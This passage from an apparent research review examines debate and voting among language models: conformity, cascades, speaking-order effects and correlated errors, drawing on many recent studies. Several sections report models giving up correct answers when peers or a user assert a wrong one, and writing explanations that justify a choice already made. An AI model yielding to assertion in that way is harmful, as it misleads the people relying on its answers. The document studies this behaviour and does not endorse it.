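Accuracy and the share of unanimous wrong answers can rise together, because persuading a lone dissenter can make a wrong majority unanimous without changing the verdict. When the initial majority of Qwen copies was wrong, all the copies ended up agreeing on that same wrong answer 76 per cent of the time after debate and 54 per cent after reflection. For Llama, the figures were 76 and 43 per cent.

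A larger experiment found no gain in group accuracy from reading peers' responses. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 hard multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU-Pro dataset to five copies of GPT-4o. Where the copies disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

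On the questions with disagreement, individual accuracy rose from 36.9 per cent to 42.2 per cent when copies reconsidered alone and to 45.9 per cent when they read their peers' reasoning. Across all questions, the majority was right 76.2 per cent of the time initially and 77.35 per cent after either kind of revision. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning turned 107 wrong majority answers right and 107 right ones wrong. As with the students who chatted before voting on easy statements, the extra gain in individual accuracy did not make the group more accurate.

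### Why the control and the contested questions matter

In Batra and colleagues' experiment, three copies that had debated for three rounds counted as 1.07 effective voters by the formula n/(1+(n−1)ρ). Three copies that had not seen one another's answers still counted as only 1.27 to 1.62. Differences in difficulty between questions are enough to make copies tend to be right or wrong together, as with repeated samples.

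Without the reflection control, a researcher might attribute correlation to discussion when it comes from the questions. For example, if copies that never communicate are each right with probability 0.95 on four fifths of questions and 0.10 on the rest, three of them are equivalent to only about 1.28 independent voters.

Batra and colleagues also analyzed contested questions separately, meaning those on which the copies' first answers were not unanimous. This excluded many questions that are easy or hard for every copy, and the gap between debate and reflection widened. In a longer run, three debaters counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters on contested questions after twelve rounds, while three reflecting copies counted as 1.70 to 2.10. The corresponding error correlations were about 0.90 to 0.97 for debate and 0.21 to 0.38 for reflection.

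Selecting contested questions also introduces a distortion. Copies whose first answers differ cannot all be right, which lowers the initial correlation. If two of three copies are right on half the selected questions and one is right on the other half, ρ is −1/3 and the formula gives nine effective voters. The figures for contested questions therefore don't measure how independent copies usually are. They do allow a fair comparison of debate with reflection, because both conditions use the same questions.

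By the twelfth round of debate, 94 to 99 per cent of initially contested groups were unanimous, compared with about 36 per cent under reflection. After debate, Qwen's copies agreed on a wrong answer for 40 per cent of the contested questions that had a reference answer, compared with 21 per cent after reflection. The Qwen percentages are imprecise because they come from only about 45 groups.

### How a copy changes its answer

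Batra and colleagues cut each copy's reasoning short and made it choose an option, to find out when its answer changed. They looked at responses in which a copy had abandoned its previous answer. For Qwen, 65.4 per cent of the new answers in debate were already the preferred option before the copy had written any reasoning of its own, compared with 22.3 per cent in reflection. The figures for debate and reflection were 52.4 and 35.4 per cent for Llama, and 48.5 and 12.6 per cent for Gemma.

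Replacing a copy's reasoning with neutral filler text left Qwen's gap between debate and reflection intact. Replacing it with reasoning about a different question shrank the gap from 43 points to less than 5. The explanation a copy writes after reading its peers' responses therefore often justifies a choice it had already made.

A copy that chooses its answer early may still have used its peers' arguments, since a model processes its whole prompt before it writes a word. Batra and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the peers' messages and measuring the odds that Qwen would prefer a disagreeing peer's answer to its own previous one. Bare answers multiplied those odds by about 1.8 on average, and reasoning without the final-answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, reasoning accounted for 69 per cent of the combined effect in Qwen and 60 per cent in Gemma. These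 shares may overstate the effect of the arguments, because reasoning can reveal an answer even without its last line.

The label on a message also affects whether a copy adopts its answer. When Batra and colleagues presented a peer's response as the copy's own previous response, without changing a word, the odds that the copy chose that answer rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt made almost no difference.

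Hao and colleagues found discouraging results on whether reasons help a copy tell right answers from wrong ones. After adjusting for how many peers shared each copy's first answer, they compared how often initially wrong copies with at least one correct peer switched to a correct answer and how often initially right copies switched to a wrong one.

| What GPT-4o copies saw | Wrong copies that adopted a correct answer | Right copies that adopted a wrong answer |
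|---|---|---|
| Peers' answers only | 33.1% | 24.4% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 40.4% | 32.1% |

Copies favoured correct answers in both conditions, so they were not following their peers blindly. Seeing reasoning raised the rates of adopting correct and wrong answers by seven to eight points each, which made copies easier to persuade but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw bare answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning. Of these changes, 146 corrected an error, 166 introduced one, and the other 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.

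Consensus usually formed around the answer that led at the start. In Batra and colleagues' study, when copies of a model split two to one and later became unanimous, the initial majority's answer won in 76 per cent of cases for Qwen, 73 per cent for Llama and 83 per cent for Gemma. These rates are only somewhat higher than the two thirds expected if each agent copied a randomly chosen member of the group every round until all agreed. For Qwen, the initial majority's answer won 76 per cent of the time both when the final consensus was right and when it was wrong.

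### Conformity among models

Other studies control what peers argue and how many of them agree. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on 400 humanities questions for which it had given the correct option a probability above 80 per cent. They added arguments from three other models for the same wrong option, followed by a statement that all three agreed. Llama switched to a wrong answer on 75.75 per cent of the questions. When one of the three argued for the correct answer instead, the rate fell to 5.25 per cent.

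Much of the effect came from the closing statement of agreement. Without that statement or the models' names, the arguments changed 35.75 per cent of answers, and restoring only the statement raised this to 81 per cent. A user who asserted the wrong answer, with no peers involved, changed 44 per cent. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) isolates the effect of assertion by keeping an asserted answer in the prompt while removing the speaker, and attributes most measured conformity to the assertion itself.

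Training with human ratings does not seem to be the main cause of conformity, though researchers often blame this training, which can reward a model for agreeing with its user. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared models before and after such training. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the models gave in at least as often before the training as after it. Susceptibility also varied greatly between models. When the arguments came from named peers, both versions of Qwen2.5-7B abandoned fewer than 5 per cent of their correct answers.

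These rates do not predict what happens in an ordinary debate among copies. If copies answer a question independently and each has at least a 0.8 chance of being right, the chance that three peers are all wrong is at most 0.2³, or 0.008. Copies are more likely to mislead one another on questions where they are evenly split or usually wrong. In *SLMJury*, which used three copies of Qwen3-4B as judges, incorrect peers swayed a correct copy in 35 to 40 per cent of initial disagreements.

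Correct peers can also lead a copy to fix an error, but it usually takes more than one. Hao and colleagues constructed groups of four peers and varied how many were right. GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6 per cent with no correct peer, 14.0 per cent with one, 61.2 per cent with two and 89.2 per cent with three. In naturally occurring debates, about half of the copies that started out wrong and kept their answer when they reconsidered alone had no correct peer, and only 11 per cent faced a correct majority.

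Making models less willing to change their answers is not an obvious remedy. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measures how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong and how often it accepts a correction when they are right. Mitigations that raise one rate lower the other. Similarly, Hao and colleagues found that an intervention that did not use the correct answer reduced both harmful and beneficial changes, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

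Not all agreement comes from conformity. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, 37 per cent of answers on disputed questions changed when copies of a model reconsidered alone. In Shu's *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven different models judged whether programs were correct. One round of debate raised unanimity from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent but changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Unanimity rose about 80 per cent as much when the models reconsidered without seeing their peers' answers, and about 92 per cent as much when they saw their peers' verdicts without the reasoning. Shu had to exclude cases with unreadable responses, and those cases were disproportionately contested, so these figures mostly describe easy programs.

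Models can also argue at length without changing their positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had two or three models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 political and social questions. Their final choice matched their initial one in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons, even though some turns included instructions to be hostile. This is evidence against the idea that models always give way, but it does not show that they would resist a factual error, because the questions had no correct answer.

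### Where debate helps

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared votes before and after two rounds of debate on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects). The table gives their results for three copies of the same model, averaged over five samples of 100 questions.

| Three copies of | CommonsenseQA, before and after | MMLU, before and after | GSM8K, before and after |
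|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 and 74.8 | 81.4 and 82.2 | 94.0 and 94.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 and 58.6 | 61.6 and 57.8 | 87.6 and 84.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.4 and 39.4 | 33.6 and 24.4 | 43.6 and 46.4 |

Wynn and colleagues also tested seven mixed groups. Across all ten groups, debate raised accuracy in six on GSM8K, three on MMLU and none on CommonsenseQA. This fits the idea that debate works best when an argument has steps that another agent can check. But the kind of task cannot be the whole explanation, since a group of three copies of Llama lost 3.4 points on GSM8K. The largest gain was on MMLU, where a group with one copy of each model rose from 57.8 to 63.4 per cent, still far below the 82.6 per cent that GPT-4o-mini scored alone.

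Batra and colleagues' best result for debate was also on reasoning. On exam and competition problems from MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, debate among copies of Qwen raised accuracy 15 points above the initial vote, but it either made no improvement or lowered accuracy on other kinds of question. The 15-point gain is hard to reconcile with the 1.1-point gain across all knowledge and reasoning questions in the main comparison, since these problems make up almost 40 per cent of that category. The 15-point figure may include numerical or unreadable answers, which the main comparison left out.

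Comparing debate with voting at an equal computing budget is a stricter test than comparing it with a single answer. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) used 23 small models to compare a three-round debate among three agents with a vote among nine independent samples. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on a common-sense benchmark, but it had no advantage over the nine-sample vote on any task. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate had a slight average advantage over voting, with many of its wins and losses cancelling out.

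Failed debates suggest why the gains are small. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 of them and attributed 65 per cent to agents reinforcing one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17 per cent, a correct answer appeared during the debate but was not selected as the final answer. These counts alone cannot show how many of the questions a vote would have got right. Among copies of one model, the clearest gains over a vote still come from models trained to debate, as in *Learning from Self-Debate*.

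Tests on the strongest models are scarce, and the most informative one used different models instead of copies of one model. *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro* (Kwak, Jo and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry to a physics competition, which combined GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. On 200 problems stated in text, the group was 79.5 per cent accurate, compared with 72.0 per cent for a single model. The gain came from comparing the three answers by physical value and choosing the majority answer.

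Further rounds, which ran only when no two models agreed, produced no net gain in correct answers. The models saw earlier solutions only if a checking step had judged them reliable, which gave them some protection from one another's errors. But repeated grading of nearly identical entries varied by one to three questions, so the test could have missed a gain of about one percentage point, which is what Batra and colleagues found in two of their small models.

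## Answering in turn or all at once

In most of the debates described so far, every copy of a model answered once before reading any other answer. Many systems instead have agents answer one after another, so only the first answer is independent. Economists analysed such sequences long before language models existed, and found that a group can fail to use most of its members' evidence even when every member reasons well.

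### How an information cascade starts

An information cascade is a sequence of choices in which people who choose later follow those who chose earlier and ignore their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) set out the standard model, and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar account of "herd behaviour" the same year.

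In the model, people take turns in a fixed order to choose between two options. The options are equally likely to be right, and everyone wants their own choice to be right. Each person has a private signal that points to the right option with probability *q*, which is above one half. The signals are independent given which option is right. Everyone sees all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

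Suppose *q* is 0.6 and the options are A and B. The first person has only a signal and follows it, so the second person can infer the first person's signal. If their own signal agrees with it, the second person makes the same choice. If the signals conflict, they cancel out, and the second person tosses a coin.

If the first two choices differ, they also cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first. If both people chose A and the third person's signal points to B, that signal cancels the first person's, so the third person's decision depends on what the second person's choice reveals. After a first choice of A, the second person also chooses A with probability 0.8 if A is right (0.6 + 0.4/2) and 0.7 if B is right (0.4 + 0.6/2). The odds are therefore eight to seven in favour of A, so the third person chooses A despite a signal for B.

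The third person would have chosen A with either signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from that choice. The fourth person therefore has the same evidence to go on as the third and also chooses A, as does everyone after that.

If A is right, the first two people start a correct cascade with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and a wrong one with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. With the remaining probability of 0.24 they choose differently, and the next two people start afresh. An endless sequence therefore settles on the right answer with probability 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28), or about 0.632. The general formula is

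$$\frac{q(q+1)}{2(1-q+q^2)}$$

Cascades start early. At *q* = 0.6, the probability that none has begun after ten people is 0.24⁵, less than one in a thousand. The table compares an endless sequence of people voting in turn with a group voting simultaneously, each following their own signal.

| Signal accuracy | Endless sequence | 3 simultaneous votes | 101 simultaneous votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.979 |
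| 0.7 | 0.753 | 0.784 | almost 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.857 | 0.896 | almost 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.940 | 0.972 | almost 1 |

Three simultaneous votes are more reliable than an endless sequence whenever signal accuracy is between one half and 1. Yet it is still reasonable for people in the sequence to follow the others. At *q* = 0.6, the third person is right with probability 0.624 and later people with probability close to 0.632, so each does slightly better than someone who chooses alone. The group loses accuracy because it never learns the later signals.

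The exact figure depends on how people break ties. If those with balanced evidence follow their own signal instead of tossing a coin, an endless sequence of voters at *q* = 0.6 reaches the right answer with probability 0.692, about the same as five people voting simultaneously.

### Showing signals, and changing the order

Cascades depend on people seeing earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Suppose the first two signals are wrong and the next four are right. If only choices are visible and the first two are wrong, everyone afterwards copies them. If everyone also discloses their signal, the third person still chooses wrongly, the fourth has balanced evidence, and the fifth chooses correctly because three of the five signals are right. When all signals are disclosed and each is right with probability 0.6, the 101st person is right with probability 0.979, the same as a majority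 of 101 simultaneous votes.

Giving people finer choices can help for the same reason. Bikhchandani and colleagues credit Lee (1991) with showing that people generally converge on the correct action when they choose from a continuous range. A stated probability of 0.55 reveals more about someone's evidence than a yes.

A long cascade is also easier to break than its length suggests, because it depends on the choices of only two people. A single public signal, even one slightly less accurate than a private signal, can make the next person use their own evidence again. With signals of accuracy 0.75, a sequence of 1,000 people ends in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. That rises to 0.86 if an average of one public signal arrives during the sequence, and to 0.98 if the average is ten.

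Having the most accurate person go first does the most damage. If the first person's signal has accuracy 0.61 and everyone else's has 0.60, the second person always follows the first, as does everyone after them, so each person is right with probability 0.61. If the first person's accuracy is 0.59, the second person trusts their own signal, so the third can learn from both earlier choices and is right with probability 0.643. An accurate person who comes late can also break a wrong cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggest that the best order may be from least to most accurate.

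They also point out that withholding the first choices for a while may lead to better decisions. If eleven people with signals of accuracy 0.6 choose without seeing one another's choices, everyone who comes later can copy their majority and be right with probability at least 0.753.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. One held two light balls and one dark, and the other held one light and two dark, so a single draw pointed to the right urn two times in three. Participants each saw a ball drawn privately from the chosen urn, then publicly predicted in turn which urn it was, earning money if they were right. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier predictions outweighed a later participant's own draw.

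Following the others was usually sensible. If people trust their own draw when the evidence is balanced, the first two predictions are right 80 per cent of the time when they match. One in five of the cascades they start is therefore wrong, however many people join. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the experiment and also observed substantial cascades when they rewarded people for agreeing with others.

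People who care only about the group's verdict have less reason to copy earlier votes. Dekel and Piccione prove in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* that the symmetric equilibria of a simultaneous vote between two options remain equilibria when such strategic voters vote one at a time, in any order.

### Anchoring on the first speaker

Early speakers can have too much influence even when nobody ignores their own evidence. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) models a group of boundedly rational people who talk until they agree. Their consensus depends on the order in which they speak, and the first speaker has a disproportionate effect on it, called anchoring.

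A simpler example shows how this can happen. Three people estimate a quantity at 60, 90 and 120. They speak in turn, and after each statement the listeners move 30 per cent of the way towards the number just stated. If they speak in order from lowest to highest, the first statement moves the other two people to 81 and 102. The second speaker therefore says 81 instead of 90, repeating part of the first speaker's opinion. After everyone has spoken once, the group's mean is 85.4. In the opposite order it is 94.6, although the starting opinions and the weight given to each statement are the same.

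Better reasoning may not remove the effect. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy found anchoring in simulations of fully rational agents who discuss how to rank several options. On average, it affected the outcome more than the speakers' social influence, the popularity of their opinions or the similarity of the group's members. But the agents' rankings express preferences, so the result concerns whose view prevails, not whether the group finds the truth.

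### Speaking order among language models

When language models speak in turn, each agent reads everything said so far, including answers from the current round. In simultaneous rounds, all agents write at the same time and read only answers from earlier rounds. *ChatEval* (2023), an early system in which models with assigned roles discuss the quality of a text, offered both. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatEval also had a version of simultaneous rounds with a summariser. Speaking in turn remains common. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, classifies 42.4 per cent of systems as sequential.

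Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, measured how speaking order affects accuracy. Each group had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The three models spoke in turn for four rounds and then voted. The study used ten pairs of models and 798 multiple-choice questions, and changed only whether the stronger model spoke before or after the two weaker copies.

| | Stronger model first | Stronger model last |
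|---|---|---|
| Disputes won by the stronger model | 79.84% | 58.83% |
| Accuracy of the final vote | 68.78% | 66.43% |

A dispute here is a question that the two models answered differently when working alone, and on which the debate ended with one of those two answers. The stronger model won 21 percentage points more of these disputes when it spoke first, but the group's accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. When the stronger model spoke last, instructing it to be less agreeable recovered 1.6 of those 2.3 points.

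The advice to let the most accurate person speak last, which this seems to contradict, assumes that people know how accurate they are and trust their own signal accordingly. A language model may lack any indication that it is the strongest in the group. When it answers last, it also receives two answers from copies of the same weaker model, which are likely to make the same mistake, and it may treat them as independent. When it answers first, the next copy receives only one answer. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the advantage of answering first from the pressure of seeing two opposing answers at once.

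In both orders the group was more accurate than the stronger model answering alone, which scored 62.3 per cent. But the debate gave that model four attempts, and there was no control in which it reflected on its own answers without debate, so part of the gain may have come from revising.

Much longer sequences can magnify small early differences. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, asked agents to recommend songs from a list of 48 new ones. The experiment covered 13 models, and each population of agents used a single model with varied personas. Every agent chose four titles, read the lyrics, and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without seeing others' recommendations. Another sixteen groups of 720 agents chose in turn and saw how many recommendations each song had received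 so far. In half of these groups, the list was also sorted by popularity.

The design follows a 2006 experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download unfamiliar songs. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far visible counts moved each group's recommendations from those of the same model without counts. The average shift was about nine times the human figure when the list was in random order, and about four times when it was sorted. When the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did for all 13 models.

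Models that scored higher on a general capability index herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure in the sorted condition. The comparison with people is rough, since people heard the music and the models read only titles and lyrics. The songs also have no correct ranking. Part of the effect may come from attention rather than deference, because agents saw the counts when choosing which songs to read and could recommend only songs they had read.

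### Answering before reading

Whether a model gives way can depend on whether it has already committed to an answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from an online forum. In simultaneous rounds between two models, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1 per cent of disputes, while the other two changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent.

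When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 became the most compliant. Each verdict it had already read in a round multiplied its odds of giving the same verdict by 9.2, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 90 per cent. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed after one round in almost 90 per cent of their debates when Claude spoke first, but in only about 40 per cent when GPT-4.1 did. When they answered separately, they immediately agreed on 66 per cent of disputes. Much of the agreement when Claude spoke first therefore came from the speaking order. The disputes have no correct verdicts, so these figures don't measure which protocol is more accurate.

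*Silent Dissent* (2026) tested commitment more directly by hiding an agent's own first answer from it before it faced a majority that disagreed. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89 per cent of questions when its answer was hidden and on 8 per cent when it could see it. Three of the four models tested gave in less often when they could see their own answer, but Llama gave in more often. The comparison was exploratory, and resisting a majority is useful only when the majority is wrong.

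Models that start from their own answers can withstand sustained opposition. In a supplementary test, Qian instructed one debater to oppose whatever the other wrote. The probability that the other debater assigned to its original choice fell by only 2.5 points for one model and 3.9 for another.

Order effects can also fade as a debate continues. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. Early on, all three expressed more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did. By the concluding remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same whether an opinionated or a neutral agent had opened the debate. A group that stops after one or two rounds would still be affected by who spoke first.

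### Sealed first answers

A group can avoid cascades in its first round by collecting all the answers before revealing any. The nominal group technique, which dates from the late 1960s, starts this way. Members write down their ideas privately, explain them in turn, take a preliminary vote, explain their votes, reflect alone and vote again. *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* (2026) describes both this procedure and planning poker, in which people keep their estimate cards face down until everyone is ready to show them.

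The Delphi method adds anonymity. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models play the experts and first estimate a quantity independently. Another model then summarises the estimates and the main arguments without saying who gave them, and the experts revise. An expert therefore cannot defer to a particular peer, although it can still defer to the average.

Conformity harms accuracy much less when agents first answer privately. Suppose 101 agents with independent signals of accuracy 0.6 answer privately and then all adopt the majority's answer. They are right with probability 0.979. If they instead answer in turn and defer to one another just as readily, they are right with probability 0.632, because they defer to the first two matching choices rather than to 101 separate answers.

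For copies of a model, whether sealed answers are more accurate depends on the mix of questions, because the copies' success rate varies between questions. On a misleading question with a success rate of 0.4, a majority vote of 101 sealed answers is right with probability 0.021, while copies that answer in turn and follow the cascade rule are right with probability 0.368. If 70 per cent of questions have a success rate of 0.6 and the rest have 0.4, sealed answers give an overall accuracy of 0.692 and answering in turn gives 0.553. Sealing is better on this mixture, but it would be worse if most questions were misleading.

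| Protocol | Independent answers among *n* agents | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking in turn | 1 | Early answers decide the outcome |
| Simultaneous rounds, counting only final answers | *n*, in the first round | Agents converge after reading the same answers |
| Sealed answers, discussion, private vote | *n*, kept for comparison | Discussion can still spread a shared mistake |

Simultaneous rounds protect independence only until the agents first read one another's answers. After that, their errors become more correlated. Later rounds can still be useful. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), agents answered alone and then repeatedly read one neighbour's latest answer. The probability they gave to the correct option sometimes rose above the highest any of them had started with. Averaging opinions cannot produce such a rise, but agents might also produce it by reconsidering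 the question without reading one another's answers.

Simultaneous rounds don't remove order effects either, because the software has to list the answers in some order. Zhang and colleagues found that answers near the end of the list had more influence. In tests with ten agents and one round of debate, placing the correct answers last raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 22.8 percentage points on both logical deduction and geometry, and GPT-4o-mini's by 3 to 4 points. Doing this deliberately requires knowing the correct answers, so their practical version puts the answers with the most agreement last. This brought smaller gains, and it gives the initial majority an extra advantage even when it is wrong.

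If every copy reads the same list, the list's order can bias them all in the same direction. Shuffling the list separately for each copy would make the effect of order vary independently between copies, so a vote could partly cancel it.

Agents may also keep their disagreement to themselves. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) gave each agent documents that no other agent had and collected a first answer from each before any exchange. In every later round, each agent gave a private answer, which the other agents did not see, and a public one. Discussion helped less when agents left their dissent out of their public answers. A private final vote can recover a dissenter's own answer, but the other agents will have had no chance to learn from the evidence behind it.

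## Whether different models make different errors

Sealed answers stop copies of a model from influencing one another, but the copies can still share misconceptions. A natural remedy is to use models from different developers instead. This helps only if those models miss different questions, or at least give different wrong answers to the same ones.

### Measuring shared errors

Raw agreement, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, is a poor measure of shared errors because two accurate models must usually agree. Researchers therefore look at how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, or at the error correlation ρ, which considers only whether each model was right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead adjust agreement for accuracy:

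$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*_obs is the observed agreement, and *c*_exp is the agreement expected from independent models that have the same accuracies and spread their errors evenly across the wrong options. Independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its chosen answer.

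The table applies these measures to three invented pairs of models answering questions with four options.

| Pair of models | Raw agreement | Same answer when both wrong | ρ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.9, independent errors | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy 0.6, always wrong together, with the same answer half the time | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy 0.6, always wrong together, never with the same answer | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |

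Raw agreement is almost the same for the first two pairs, although the models in one pair err independently and those in the other always err together. The correlation ρ is the same for the second and third pairs, but their results under plurality voting would differ, because scattered wrong answers are less likely to win. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so only the frequency of joint errors matters.

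### Accuracy and shared developers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models on Helm, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

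Models from the same company matched more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face after adjustment for accuracy and other features. In the Helm regression, accuracy had a larger effect than a shared company. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face the corresponding increase was 5 points, less than the effect of a shared company.

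Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes on both benchmarks they used. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

The trend does not prove that developers' training methods are converging. The few questions that accurate models miss may have an especially plausible wrong option, or the benchmark's answer may be wrong. In either case, accurate models would tend to give the same answer and be marked wrong, even if their training methods had nothing in common.

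In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) account for both question difficulty and tempting wrong options. For each pair among 18 models, they estimate a question's difficulty from how many of the other 16 models miss it, then estimate how often each model in the pair fails at that difficulty. If each fails on 10 per cent of such questions and their errors are independent, both should fail on 1 per cent. A higher rate of joint failure suggests a shared weakness. They similarly estimate the appeal of each wrong option from the other models' choices.

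Excess shared errors appeared both within and between the six model families, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cause is unknown. Developers may use overlapping training text or train one model on another's outputs. Two models could also be weak in the same subject, which a single difficulty score would not capture.

Other recent audits suggest that choosing models from different developers reduces error correlation only a little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges of short texts. Pairs from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different families 0.39. The three most correlated pairs all came from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*,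 found average correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges trained identically except for the random seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. With an average correlation of 0.24, even a very large panel would be worth at most 4.2 independent voters, compared with about 2.7 at the higher correlations. Using different models therefore adds some independence, but far less than the number of models suggests.

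### Votes among different models

Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel was right 72 per cent of the time, but would have been right about 94 per cent of the time if the judges had erred independently given the correct label and the item's difficulty. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. The "correct" label on this test is the one that 100 people chose most often, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

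In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) asked three models from different developers to decide how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.36 independent voters. Batra and colleagues found that three copies of one model that revised separately were equivalent to 1.27 to 1.62 independent voters. The comparison is rough because the questions differ. Kota's models also read the same retrieved documents, a common cause of error that using different models does not remove.

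*SLMJury* formed all ten possible juries of three from its five most accurate small models. The juries scored between 88.82 and 89.61 per cent, while the best single judge scored 89.55. If the models' errors had been independent, the best jury would have scored about 96.8 per cent. However, all five models came from the Phi-4 and Qwen3 families, so the juries were less varied than they could have been.

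In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 per cent of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but only 84.3 per cent were answered correctly by the majority. Of the models that missed a question, an average of 87 per cent chose the same wrong option.

| Panel | Models | Majority vote (%) | Best single model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
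| Kohli, SNLI (another test of sentence pairs) | 9 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI (choosing the better explanation) | 9 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Kohli, RewardBench (choosing the better response) | 9 | 92.7 | 95.5 |
| Kota, prediction markets | 3 | 82.9 | 82.4 |
| *SLMJury*, best jury | 3 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3 | 90.5 |

The last column overstates how well the single models perform, because the researchers picked the best one after seeing the results. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, measured the size of this effect using every group of two to four models from a pool of 30. On MMLU-Pro, a vote among three models beat its best member in 10 per cent of the 4,060 trios. When Kim used half the questions to choose the best member and the other half to test it, the vote won in 19 per cent of trios. Voting may therefore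 be sensible when nobody knows which model is best, but it seldom beats a well-chosen model.

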